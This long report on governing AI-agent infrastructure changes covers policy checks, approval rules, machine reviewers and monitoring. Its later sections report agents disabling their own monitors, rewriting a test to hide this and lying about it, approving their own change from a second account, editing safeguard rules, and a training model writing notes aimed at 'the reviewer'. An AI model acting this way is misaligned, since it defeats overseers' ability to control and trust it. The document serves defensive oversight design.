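Depending on the result, the pipeline might allow a new label without comment, attach a warning to a more expensive machine, or block a change that opens a database port to the internet. It might hold a new firewall rule until a named network engineer approves it. Agents receive a refusal as text and can try again, so reviewers don't have to keep explaining the same mistake.

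The blog post *Policy-as-Code Gates for AI-Generated Infrastructure Changes* (2026) recommends blocking only a short list of dangerous outcomes, such as public exposure, loss of encryption and destructive replacements, and issuing warnings for the rest. If every rule blocks, work slows down and people look for ways around the rules. Each exception should have an owner, a ticket and an end date. Otherwise exceptions pile up until the rule protects little.

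The post also warns that a green check creates false confidence, and its own sample code shows why. One sample rule is meant to block internet access to Redis, an in-memory data store that listens on port 6379, but it examines only newly created, free-standing firewall rules whose port range begins at exactly 6379. A firewall rule that opens ports 6000 to 7000 would pass, and so would one written inside a firewall's own block, where the web shop keeps its rules. Similarly, a sample script that lists replacements matches "delete, create" but not "create, delete", the order that Terraform records when it builds the new object before removing the old one. Neither mistake is unusual. People write rules for the cases they have in mind, and an agent that produces many variations of a change will eventually produce one they did not anticipate.

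Rules can also give wrong results when the values they test are known only after apply. In the Terraform test tasks that Jouini (2026) updated for *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, some rules had been failing correct answers for this reason. A rule that accepts unknown values would instead let a wrong value through. For the most serious risks, it is safer to ask a person when a value is unknown.

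Rules therefore need tests and reviewers of their own. *RegoMender* (2026) reports that repairing faulty Rego still depends largely on experts debugging by hand or on improvised exchanges with language models. Agents can also write the rules, but a rule that runs may still make the wrong decision. In *Reparo* (2026), models turned access requirements into rules for 228 software repositories, and after automatic repair at least 99% of the larger models' Rego rules were valid. But in one comparison, rules written by a Claude model gave the expected answer in only 76.3% of 2,473 test cases from GPT-5.4. In the rest, either the rule or the test case was wrong, and someone has to find out which.

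Conditions omitted from an access rule are especially dangerous. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) includes a check for requirements such as "their own records", because a model may write a rule that grants access to records without checking whose they are. The rule looks tidy and passes any test that only checks whether the right person gets in. A reviewer needs tests that check whether the rule refuses the people it should, preferably written by someone other than the agent that wrote the rule.

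### Proving what an access policy allows

For changes to access policies, software can do better than testing individual examples. In a 2018 paper on automated reasoning about access policies, Amazon's researchers described Zelkova, a tool that translates a policy into a logical formula. The formula covers every possible request, including who is asking, for which action, on which resource and under what conditions, such as the network address. A program called a solver then looks for requests that satisfy the formula.

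To check whether a new policy is broader than an old one, the solver searches for a request *r* that the new policy allows and the old one does not:

> new(*r*) is true and old(*r*) is false

If no such *r* exists, the new policy allows no request that the old one denied, including requests nobody thought to test. If an agent replaced the name of one storage bucket with an asterisk, tests that sent requests to the old bucket would still pass, but the solver would find a request to another bucket that only the new policy allows. Amazon uses this kind of reasoning to detect storage buckets open to the public, and its IAM Access Analyzer service lets customers check whether an edited policy grants new access.

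The proof shows only that the new policy is no broader than the old one, so both may be too generous. It covers only the policies submitted to the solver, so a second policy attached to the same role can still grant access that the first does not. It also depends on a correct translation of Amazon's access rules into logic. Finally, it covers only what a program is permitted to do, and a program permitted to delete old backups may still delete the wrong ones. A reviewer can use the solver to establish that access has not grown and focus on whether the program needs that access at all.

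### How often AI-written infrastructure code is faulty

How much of this checking is needed depends on how many mistakes agents make, and the published figures vary with the model and the definition of success. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 edits to existing projects in Amazon's CDK, a tool for describing infrastructure in ordinary programming languages. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 34%. It dates from early 2025, and later models do much better at infrastructure work in general.

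Jouini's test is more useful for review because it separates three checks. The models wrote Terraform files for 186 tasks on Amazon's cloud. Terraform checked whether each file was valid, then whether it could compute a plan. Open Policy Agent then tested whether the plan met the task's requirements. The table shows the results of a single attempt.

| Model | Passed everything | Invalid file | No plan | Failed the rules |
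|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.4% | 28 | 14 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 76 | 15 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 14.0% | 144 | 7 | 9 |

The strongest model wrote far fewer invalid files, but more of its work failed at the final check. Reviewers should expect newer models to make fewer obvious errors too, with a larger share of their faults in files that look correct and produce a plan. Feedback helps a great deal. GPT-4o passed 84.4% of the tasks when it had access to documentation and up to three retries. Many of its remaining failures came from requirements it hadn't been told about, and it passed 93.0% when it could also read the rules.

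A valid file can still be insecure. Vargas, Mansilhao and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, tested seven models on 17 tasks involving storage, encryption keys and networks. They ran the valid files through two scanners, Checkov and Trivy, which look for known insecure settings. When the prompt did not mention security, Claude Opus 4's files passed Trivy in 4 of 134 comparable cases and Checkov in none. When the prompt listed the scanners' own rules, they passed Trivy in 124 cases and Checkov in 31. GPT-5.4 wrote more valid files than any other model, but even with the detailed prompt its files passed Trivy in only about one case in six. A file passed Checkov only if it failed no checks, which is a strict standard because some of the checks concern minor settings.

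People also leave insecure settings in their files, so the evidence above does not show that agents are worse. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran the same three scanners on 1,196 AI-written files and 634 human-written ones. Among files of similar size, those from the 12 model configurations had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human-written files. The ratio was 4.9 for files with one resource and 1.4 for those with twenty or more, where the difference was not statistically significant. Shaw concludes that the short snippets reviewers are most likely to approve without close scrutiny carry the greatest relative risk.

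The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because 52 of the 100 prompts asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port. Without those prompts, the models still had at least 2.4 times as many findings as people. A scanner finding is also not necessarily a hole an attacker could use. Barrak and colleagues studied a different kind of fault, which they call sustainability smells, in real pull requests. They matched 2,645 agent pull requests with human ones and found no detectable difference in how often the two groups introduced these smells.

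Repairs need at least as much scrutiny as new files. Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, asked three models to repair 70 files that each contained a known security fault. The tools could read every repaired file, but with one attempt, only 32% to 50% of the repairs removed the fault without adding another. When the models received the checker's results and had up to two more attempts, the figure rose to between 68% and 92%. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was supposed to fix an unencrypted disk but removed the server's public address instead. A busy reviewer might accept that change because removing a public address usually improves security.

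A repair can even pass the check and leave the danger in place. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) studied 288 repairs by three older models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite removed the reported finding in 83.3% of its repairs, but Terraform could compute a plan for only 39.6%. Among the real-world repairs whose plans could be compared, the researchers judged that between 57% and 71%, depending on the model, had cleared the scanner's finding without removing the weakness. In several, the agent had rearranged an access policy so that the scanner missed a wildcard permission that was still there. Few real-world repairs could be compared this way (14 of 68 for Gemini), so the percentages are uncertain, but they are a reason for caution about Jouini's result. Showing an agent the rules helps it meet requirements it would otherwise miss, but also shows it what is enough to pass the check.

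### What a reviewable proposal contains

A good proposal starts with its intent: who asked for the change, why, in which account it will take effect, and what must stay as it is. A reviewer should not have to reconstruct this from six changed lines. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025), a study of errors in Terraform tasks, observes that correct infrastructure code depends on operational requirements that people rarely write down, and traces part of the difficulty of AI-written configuration to this. For the orders database, "encrypt the storage and keep every existing order" would be enough. Anyone who reads that sentence next to "1 to destroy" in the plan can see that the plan is wrong, which they could not see from "turn on encryption".

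The proposal should include the plan, with a reason for each deletion, replacement and new permission. The pipeline should attach the plan and the results of the policy rules, so that the agent cannot omit or alter any part of either. The agent's own explanation can help reviewers understand the plan but does not replace it.

Test evidence has to cover more than whether the service came back. In the repair and deployment tasks of Gao and colleagues, agents did well at restoring service but passed only 38.9% of the checks on cleaning up afterwards. Those checks came from only two tasks, so the figure may not be typical. Still, every combination of model and software left something unfinished, such as remnants of a deployment. For the orders database, a team could rehearse the change on a copy, count the orders before and after, restart the new database, and list what someone must later remove.

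Expected effects cover what the plan leaves out: how long the shop will be closed, how much slower it may run, what the change will cost, and who will have access to the data. Numbers are best because the team can compare them with what happens. If the expected downtime is ten minutes and the shop is still closed after thirty, the person on call knows to stop and roll back the change.

The last part explains how to reverse the change and when that method stops working. An engineer who understood the encryption problem would stop new orders, take a snapshot, make an encrypted copy of it, start a second database from the copy and direct the shop to it, rather than edit the existing database. The old database would stay in place for a week, at the cost of running both. Until the shop reopens, the engineer can reverse the change by restoring the old address. After that, the new database contains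 orders that the old one lacks, and someone has to copy them to the old database before switching back.

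## Deciding who may approve, and protecting the approval rules

A reviewer who notices "1 to destroy" in a plan can save the orders database only if the change cannot go ahead without that reviewer's approval. The third premise, that people can withhold approval and an agent cannot override them, therefore depends on settings in the code-hosting service. Those settings determine whose approval counts, how many approvals a change needs, and whether an approval remains valid after later edits.

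Most of them apply an idea from accounting called separation of duties, under which nobody can carry out a sensitive task alone from start to finish. For example, the clerk who enters an invoice cannot also authorise the payment. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice, and a second person has a chance to catch an honest clerk's mistake.

### Authors, requesters and approvers

The basic rule is that authors may not approve their own pull requests, which prevents a person or an agent from merging work that nobody else has seen. The hosting service must also reject edits sent straight to the shared version of the files, the main branch, because an author could otherwise skip the pull request. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely tried to force its edits into a repository's main branch or used login credentials in ways the user had not intended.

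Agents also make it harder to say who the author of a change is. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to encrypt the orders database and then approves the agent's pull request. The record shows two accounts, but only one person took part. If the request itself was a mistake, the engineer will probably miss it, because the edit does what they asked for. A colleague who wasn't involved in the request is more likely to ask what happens to the existing orders.

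GitHub has a rule against this for its own coding agent, Copilot. The person who asked Copilot for a pull request may approve it, but GitHub does not count that approval towards the required number, so someone else has to approve as well.

GitHub can apply the rule because it has a record of who started Copilot's task. It may not have one for another company's agent. If that agent works under the engineer's account, GitHub treats the engineer as the author and the ordinary rule applies. But if the agent has its own account, as HashiCorp recommends, the engineer who assigned the task looks like an independent reviewer. An organisation that gives agents their own accounts therefore needs to record who assigned each task and stop that person from giving the required approval.

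Counting accounts can also fail if an agent uses more than one. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that an agent had approved its own change from a second account, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Organisations can guard against this by accepting approvals only from accounts that belong to identified staff, and by giving agents credentials that cannot submit approvals.

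Reviewers can also become authors, because GitHub lets them add their own edits to Copilot's branch or tell Copilot in a comment what to change. A reviewer who fixes a firewall rule this way and then approves the pull request has approved a fix that nobody else checked. For such cases, GitHub has an optional setting that requires approval from someone other than the person who pushed the latest edit.

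### Approvals that lapse

An approval should cover only what the reviewer saw. Suppose an agent opens a pull request that adds a label to the web shop's server, and a reviewer approves it. The agent then responds to another comment with a new commit, which happens to include the line that encrypts the orders database. If the old approval still counts, the agent can merge a change that nobody examined. Repositories can prevent this by cancelling approvals when new commits arrive.

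The rule's drawback is that correcting a spelling mistake cancels an approval just as adding a firewall rule does. Agents make small corrections quickly, so a reviewer may have to approve the same pull request several times, and is unlikely to read it as carefully the fifth time. GitHub advises reviewers to send Copilot their comments in a batch, which reduces the number of rounds. A team can also wait until the automatic checks have passed before requesting review.

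### Named owners and second approvals

A rule that someone else must approve does not ensure that this person understands the change. A web designer's approval normally counts as much as a database administrator's. Many teams therefore name code owners, people who must approve any change to particular files. On GitHub, a team lists them in a file like this one:

```
*                           @shop/engineers
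/infrastructure/network/    @shop/network-team
/infrastructure/database/   @shop/data-team
/policy/                    @shop/platform-team
/.github/                   @shop/platform-team
```

The last line that matches a file determines its owners, so the general rule at the top covers only files that no later line matches. One approval from the owning team is enough. A change that touches both the network and the database needs an approval from each team.

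Assigning approvers by file does not always work for infrastructure, because an edit in the engineers' folder, such as a new module version, can replace a database that the data team looks after. The plan would show the replacement, so a pipeline can require the data team's approval whenever the plan deletes or replaces a database, whichever file caused it.

The list of owners also needs an owner, because an agent could otherwise propose a new list first and make the sensitive change afterwards. Editing the list in the same pull request as the sensitive change would not exempt it, since GitHub reads the list from the branch that the change will merge into. In the example, the list is stored in the `.github` folder, so the platform team has to approve any edit to it.

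For the most serious changes, such as deleting a production database or giving a program administrator rights, one approver may not be enough. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to sensitive resources such as its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so an intruder who takes over one employee's account cannot get access with that account alone. Infrastructure teams can apply the same rule to dangerous plans. For agent-written changes, both approvers should be people other than the one who assigned the task.

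Two approvers may each assume that the other has read the plan. A team can reduce this risk by giving each approver something different to check. For the orders database, one might restore a backup and count the orders while the other reviews the plan.

### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

An organisation can also choose approvers by seniority. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, summarises a Financial Times report about an email from Dave Treadwell, Amazon's senior vice president of e-commerce services. According to the newspaper, Amazon planned to use part of a weekly meeting on recent outages to introduce new limits on engineers' use of AI, including a requirement that more senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff.

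Amazon disputed this account, telling Fortune that the meeting was a regular operations review and that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* also reports both the rule and Amazon's dispute of it. The public accounts do not show whether Treadwell's email described a plan that Amazon dropped, a rule for some teams only, or something the newspaper misunderstood.

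Whatever Amazon did, the reported rule addresses a real problem. Agents let junior engineers produce changes they could not have written and may not be able to judge. Inexperience used to limit what these engineers could attempt. The rule would replace that limit with a check by someone who knows the system.

But seniority is only a rough guide to risk. The rule would require senior review when a junior engineer uses AI to add a label, but not when a senior engineer uses it to change a database. It also takes time from senior engineers, who have the least to spare. And it works only if Amazon knows which changes are AI-assisted, which is difficult to tell when engineers copy an agent's suggestions into their own commits. A rule based on what the plan would do, such as requiring a second approval whenever a database is replaced, avoids these problems because it applies to everyone.

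### Counting a machine's approval

Copilot reviews pull requests as well as writing them. Its reviews were only advice until September 2026, when GitHub gave organisations the option of counting its approval towards the number that a repository requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* explains that every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready, which has no formal effect by itself. If administrators switch approvals on, Copilot can also submit a formal approval, which new commits cancel.

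The option to let Copilot approve pull requests is off by default. An enterprise can keep it off everywhere or let its organisations decide. An organisation can enable it for all or some of its repositories, or leave the choice to each repository's administrators, who can also restrict the file paths that Copilot may approve. *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026) gives the example of a team that lets Copilot approve documentation and test data but requires a person to approve login and payment code.

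Smith also notes that in late August GitHub extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. GitHub did not say in its announcement whether Copilot's approval can count towards a pull request that Copilot wrote. If it can, an engineer working in a repository that requires one approval could ask Copilot for a change and merge it on Copilot's approval. The rule that excludes the requester's approval would still be in force, but no second person would have looked at the change. Organisations should check this before they enable Copilot's approvals, and should require human approval for any agent-written change that could do serious harm.

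The best reason to count a machine's approval is that reviewers' time is scarce. Suppose a team receives thirty pull requests a day and can properly examine twenty. If ten only correct documentation or add labels, a machine could approve those and leave people enough time for the rest. Little would be lost, because people often approve such changes at a glance. The record would also be more accurate, since it would no longer list a person as having reviewed them. Smith advises teams to begin with low-risk code and measure the results before they extend the machine's authority.

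One objection concerns accountability. Smith points out that a tool doesn't get fired or sit in the meeting where a team works out what went wrong. An engineer who approves a bad change may have to explain it to colleagues and repair it at night, so they have a reason to read carefully. An organisation can partly restore accountability by naming a person who answers for everything the tool approves, but that person will not have seen most of it.

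A second, independent reviewer is useful mainly for noticing what the author missed. If a model does not know that turning on encryption forces Terraform to replace a database, it may write an edit that turns on encryption and then approve it, even if it does not favour its own work. Anthropic tested for such favouritism by having models grade outputs they knew to be their own. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed effectively none, but the test would not detect gaps in knowledge that the author and reviewer share.

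Using several different models for important reviews lowers the risk that models collude or that a single model overlooks a serious problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined one of Anthropic's safety assessments in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and recommended that the company do this, ideally with people verifying the models' judgements.

Agents can also write text that sways a machine reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model in training that began to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove the habit. A person would probably find such a note odd, but a machine reviewer might treat it as evidence that the change was safe. This problem and shared ignorance would remain even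 if machine reviewers became very good at finding ordinary faults.

The most basic objection to letting a machine approve changes is that no person gets the chance to refuse a particular change. People still decide which kinds of change the machine may approve, so their authority depends on how well they draw that boundary. Drawing it by file path works well for documentation but badly for infrastructure, because a line that adds a label and a line that destroys a database can sit in the same block of the same file. A safer boundary would let the machine approve a change only if its plan contains no deletion, replacement, new permission or new network access.

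Letting a machine refuse changes is much less risky than letting it approve them, since a mistaken refusal only delays a change. A team still has to decide who may overrule the machine. Anthropic describes a case in which automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so models trained on those tasks for longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing flags. In an infrastructure pipeline, a team could require anyone who dismisses a flag to write down a reason and get a second person's agreement when the flag concerns data loss or public access.

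### When agents edit the safeguards

An agent that cannot get a change past a rule may try to change the rule. Suppose the pipeline blocks the encryption edit because of the policy rule against destroying stateful resources. The agent's instructions are to make all checks pass, and it opens a second pull request:

```
- stateful_types = [database, disk, storage_bucket, message_queue]
+ stateful_types = [disk, storage_bucket, message_queue]
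```

The edit's description is "Fix false alarm in deletion check". The plan is empty because the edit changes no server or database, and the automatic tests pass, so a busy reviewer has little reason to stop. Once someone merges the edit, the encryption change reaches its own reviewer with a green check beside it.

Other safeguards are just as easy to weaken with a small edit. An edit to a pipeline file can let the pipeline continue after a failed test. An edit to a permission file can allow the pipeline to grant itself new rights, and one to a logging file can leave out the service where the agent works. People usually notice mistakes in ordinary infrastructure eventually, because a page stops loading or a bill goes up. A mistake in a safeguard causes no trouble until some other fault gets past it, so people may not notice it for months.

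GitHub calls its pipeline files workflows. When Copilot pushes a change, workflows do not run until a person has looked at the change and pressed a button, because they can have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert to edits in the workflow folder. Administrators can turn off the approval requirement, which is convenient but lets workflows run without anyone's permission.

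### OpenAI's monitoring incidents

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two AI agents working inside the company had weakened systems for catching misbehaving agents. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring and took routine instructions as permission to weaken it. Neither agent was attacking anything. OpenAI dates the first incident to 3 October and says it discovered the other on 6 October.

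The earlier case involved GPT-6.1 Sol. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, explains that a researcher had asked the agent to build test tasks from staff feedback in Slack, a workplace chat service, and told it not to post messages there while it searched. When the monitor stalled, the agent at first concluded that this instruction did not cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent, a second agent working under it, agreed and warned against silencing them. Then the main agent reversed its decision, and the subagent removed everyone from the list of alert recipients. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no one received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

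In the other case, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to move a program to a new setup by copying an existing pull request. Another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the work to a subagent, it weakened this instruction to keeping monitoring "as appropriate" to the code they were copying. Astra and the subagent then treated the monitor as optional, removed it, and replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required monitoring to be absent. When the user asked whether Astra had removed the monitor, it falsely said no.

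The replaced test matters most for change review. A reviewer who relied on automatic tests would have seen them pass, and the same tests would have failed if someone had restored the monitor. Comparing the change with the pull request it copied would not have helped, because the two matched. The agent gave a false answer when asked. Only a reviewer who knew the program had to have a monitor, and looked for it in the edit, would have found the problem.

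No automatic control stopped either run. OpenAI already required a machine reviewer called Auto-Review for all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. The company has since given Auto-Review specific instructions about monitoring. OpenAI also plans to require an argument that each type of workload is adequately monitored, and to automatically shut down any workload that doesn't meet this requirement.

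OpenAI has not determined whether the agents followed instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). ABC News reports that the company considers "benign" over-persistence a possible explanation, meaning that the agents were too determined to finish the job. OpenAI plans to compare how its models behave in matched situations and to examine their internal activity.

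The distinction matters for predicting what the models will do next, but much less for designing permissions, because whatever its motive, an agent cannot remove a monitor that its credentials give it no access to. OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which an agent, while still monitored itself, started new software with monitoring switched off.

### Keeping the safeguards out of agents' reach

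The usual remedy is to give the safeguards their own owners and credentials. A team moves its policy rules, pipeline instructions, permissions and monitoring settings into a separate repository that a security or platform team maintains and agents cannot write to. The pipeline fetches the rules from there each time it checks a plan. An agent that considers a rule mistaken can explain why in a written request, and an owner decides whether to edit the rule.

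A separate repository does not protect the running system. If the ordinary pipeline's key can switch off logging in the cloud account, an agent can get logging switched off by persuading someone to merge a change that does it. That key should therefore have no power over audit logs, alerts or its own permissions. The key that can change those should belong to a second pipeline, which only the safeguards' owners can start. Amazon's cloud also lets an organisation set a limit on an account's permissions that even the account's administrators cannot exceed.

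The separation has to apply to agents as well as teams. Security engineers use agents too, and an agent that runs with a security engineer's permissions can edit the rules meant to restrain it. The newspaper account of the Kiro outage described an agent inheriting permissions in the same way. Security engineers can still use agents to draft rules, provided each agent runs under its own restricted account and a person moves the draft into the protected repository.

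Standing instructions for agents can switch off safeguards, so they belong on the list of protected files, and someone should check from time to time whether they still make sense. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an agent that an employee had set to work on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start subagents with their permission checks switched off. One subagent deleted a large number of other jobs, and Anthropic learned about the subagents only because of the deletion. The company believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this because nothing was monitoring the work.

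Tests of the safeguards should also be out of the agents' reach, and they should check the running system, because a correct file does not prove that the system follows it. Anthropic uses automatic tests like this for new infrastructure code. For example, if two machines are not supposed to exchange network traffic, a test checks that they cannot. A team could also test its alerts by triggering a harmless one every day and checking that the person on call receives it. This would have revealed the problem in the GPT-6.1 Sol case, where the monitor was working but its alerts reached nobody.

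These protections slow down legitimate work. A new service needs new alerts, and its developers may have to wait for the platform team to add them, so the organisation has to employ enough people to maintain its safeguards. Teams can reduce this delay by allowing agents to add alerts in ordinary pull requests while reserving removals for the owners. They have to define removals broadly, because an added line can also weaken a safeguard, for example by creating an exception to a policy rule or a filter that hides certain alerts.

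### Pull-request review in Anthropic's risk reports

AI companies rely on the same rules when they use their own models to build their systems. Anthropic publishes reports on whether a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could sabotage the company from within. Its pilot report, which covered its Claude Opus 4 models, listed pull-request monitoring among the safeguards (Anthropic, 2025).

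According to the February 2026 report, people review code before it enters Anthropic's shared repositories. This covers most of the significant code for infrastructure and model development, but only some research code. A Claude model also reviews proposed changes, mainly to infrastructure. It looks for common errors, obvious security holes and differences between a change's stated purpose and its actual effect, but it cannot block a merge.

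Another Claude model monitors what employees' coding agents do. For more than 90% of employees, it examined at least 10% of code edits and commands. Anthropic does not consider any of these measures strong by itself, but argues that together they would probably expose a model of Opus 4.6's ability if it attempted many actions that strongly suggested sabotage. The argument is weaker for a single, well-hidden change. The report rates monitoring and related safeguards as a moderate protection against a model planting a hidden weakness in code.

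In test results Anthropic published, the monitoring model flagged 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, and at least 98% in each of two sets of simulated attacks from outside researchers. But a person may not see a flagged problem. The monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week, other models filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not tested this process from end to end. It also found that employees' checks of agents' commands were weak, even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task.

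METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It recommended extending the monitoring from 10% to nearly all activity, and red-teaming the review processes, including pull-request review, by having people try to get harmful changes past them. The previous year, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had similarly suggested testing the monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave, or on known incidents, to allow firmer claims about how well they work.

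METR's recommendation on pull requests applies to any organisation that counts review as a safeguard. A rule requiring approval shows only that someone approved each change. To learn whether reviewers would stop a harmful change, an organisation has to send them harmful changes in a setting where nothing can reach production and count how many they refuse.

By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists pull-request reviews among its "blocking interventions", alongside isolated test environments and the protection of model weights. Anthropic also says that infrastructure code now goes through automated review before it merges. According to the report, monitoring still misses some agents' work, and there are simple ways to disable it. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring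 system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

Separation of duties applies to these outside reviews too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the August report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says none of its conclusions were changed. Still, a company that can veto its reviewer's findings has a power that the author of a pull request does not have in a well-run repository.

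## What happens to human review when agents write most changes

Approval rules can ensure that a person consents to every change before it goes ahead, but not that the person has time to read it. Suppose ten engineers do all of a team's reviewing, each for an hour a day, or 600 minutes in total. The table compares a day on which people write the changes with a day on which agents do. The numbers of changes are illustrative, but the sizes are medians that Barrak and colleagues found for infrastructure pull requests on GitHub.

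| Who writes the changes | Changes a day | Lines per change | Minutes per change | Lines a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 71 | 15 | 4.7 |
| Agents | 120 | 302 | 5 | 60 |

At sixty lines a minute, each reviewer would have to read one line a second without pausing to look at the plan. To go back to 4.7 lines a minute, the team would need about 128 reviewers. At that slower pace, the ten reviewers would finish nine of the agents' changes each day and leave 111 unread.

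An hour a day is a reasonable guess for time spent on review. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites 6.4 hours a week for open-source developers, by their own estimate, and 3.2 hours at Google. With Google's figure, reviewers would have to read the agents' changes at 94 lines a minute. In a 2009 study by Kemerer and Paulk, programmers who checked their own exercises at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects. That limit is 3.3 lines a minute, so the reviewers in the example were already rushing when people wrote all the changes.

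Line count is a crude measure of work, because configuration files are repetitive and a reviewer who starts with the plan may need only a minute to see that a long change deletes nothing. But a few huge changes probably pull the average size well above the median, which would make the real total higher. These corrections are unlikely to close a gap of thirteen to one.

Critics expect people to give up their authority without deciding to, because reviewers under pressure will keep approving changes, only faster. Managers would notice a backlog of reviews and act on it, but hurried approvals are harder to see. In *The Merge Is the Signature*, Voss points out that an approved and merged change looks the same in the history whether someone followed it through to production, clicked approve because a colleague was waiting, or let a rule merge it. Auditors and engineers who later rely on that history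 take the approval as a considered judgement.

The loss may also be self-reinforcing. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, warns that teams that rubber-stamp changes lose their mental model of the system, and with it their ability to direct the agents working on it.

### Infrastructure changes on GitHub

Barrak and colleagues collected pull requests from 49,241 repositories, dated January 2025 to May 2026. Monthly volume almost tripled over that time, from 12,700 to 35,400. Agents' requests account for only about a third of the increase. The combined number of requests from bots (simple programs that mostly update dependencies) and from people or undetected agents more than doubled.

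The researchers separated disclosed agents, named in the pull request's account or description, from silent agents, identifiable only from traces in the commits. The table's last column gives results for pull requests within the same repository, adjusted for size, tool and month.

| Author | Share of requests | Median lines | Median files | Merged | Merged, compared with people's requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
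| People | 57.1% | 71 | 4 | 78.9% | |
| Bots | 31.8% | 26 | 1 | 51.8% | 29.9 points less often |
| Silent agents | 8.0% | 302 | 8 | 87.4% | 4.0 points less often |
| Disclosed agents | 3.1% | 247 | 7 | 76.3% | 10.4 points less often |

Within a single repository, maintainers merge agents' requests slightly less often than people's, and the kind of change does not explain the gap. Disclosed agents have the lowest merge rate, perhaps because a visible agent attracts closer scrutiny, or because developers supervise such work less before submitting it. Maintainers merge a high share of undisclosed agents' requests overall, but this does not show that they review agents more leniently than people. Developers tend to use these agents in repositories that merge most requests anyway, where people's own requests succeed 86.2% of the time, against 75.6% elsewhere.

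Maintainers also show little extra suspicion of agents' requests that broaden someone's permissions, where suspicion would be most useful. They merged these requests about as readily as similar ones from people. An estimated 14.2% of silent agents' requests broadened permissions, compared with 9.8% of people's, although the researchers do not consider that difference established. Among agents' requests that added to existing infrastructure, 24.1% broadened permissions.

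The third premise of the case for review was that people can withhold approval and sometimes do. The GitHub data contain few clear examples. Among requests closed without merging, maintainers explicitly rejected an estimated 5.0% of those from people, 2.8% of those from silent agents and 6.4% of those from disclosed agents. These estimates are rough because the hand-checked sample contained only 19 explicit rejections. Nobody gave a reason for closing more than half of the silent agents' unmerged requests and three quarters of the disclosed agents'. The researchers also read 60 closed agent requests from the categories that maintainers merged less often. Another request had replaced 12 of them, and only 4 of the closures explicitly concerned work done by an agent. Someone who closes a request without explanation may be refusing the change, or may just be clearing out a request that is no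 longer needed.

A merge rate doesn't show how carefully reviewers read the changes. Two teams could each receive 100 changes, merge 85 and reject 15 that had serious faults. If 16 of the first team's changes had serious faults and 60 of the second's did, the first team put one seriously faulty change into production and the second put 45. A high merge rate can also hide careful review, because reviewers may have required fixes before accepting a change. Barrak and colleagues themselves say that merging measures acceptance, not quality.

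The data are also limited because most reviewers on GitHub were looking mainly at the work of people and bots. Even in the last month of the data, agents wrote less than a quarter of the requests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by contrast, puts Claude's share of the code merged at the company in May 2026 at more than 80%. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one counts requests and the other counts code, and agents' requests are longer. Studying what happens when agents write nearly everything requires looking inside companies.

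### Inside companies

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity. But the quantity is itself a problem for reviewers, who have more code to check.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which announced an automated reviewer in March, said that code review had become a bottleneck and that customers reported many pull requests getting "skims rather than deep reads". When Anthropic adopted the tool itself, the share of its pull requests that drew substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as wrong. Human reviewers had therefore probably been missing a good deal, although the 16% alone doesn't prove neglect, because many changes need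 no comment. Anthropic sells the tool, so it benefits from this comparison.

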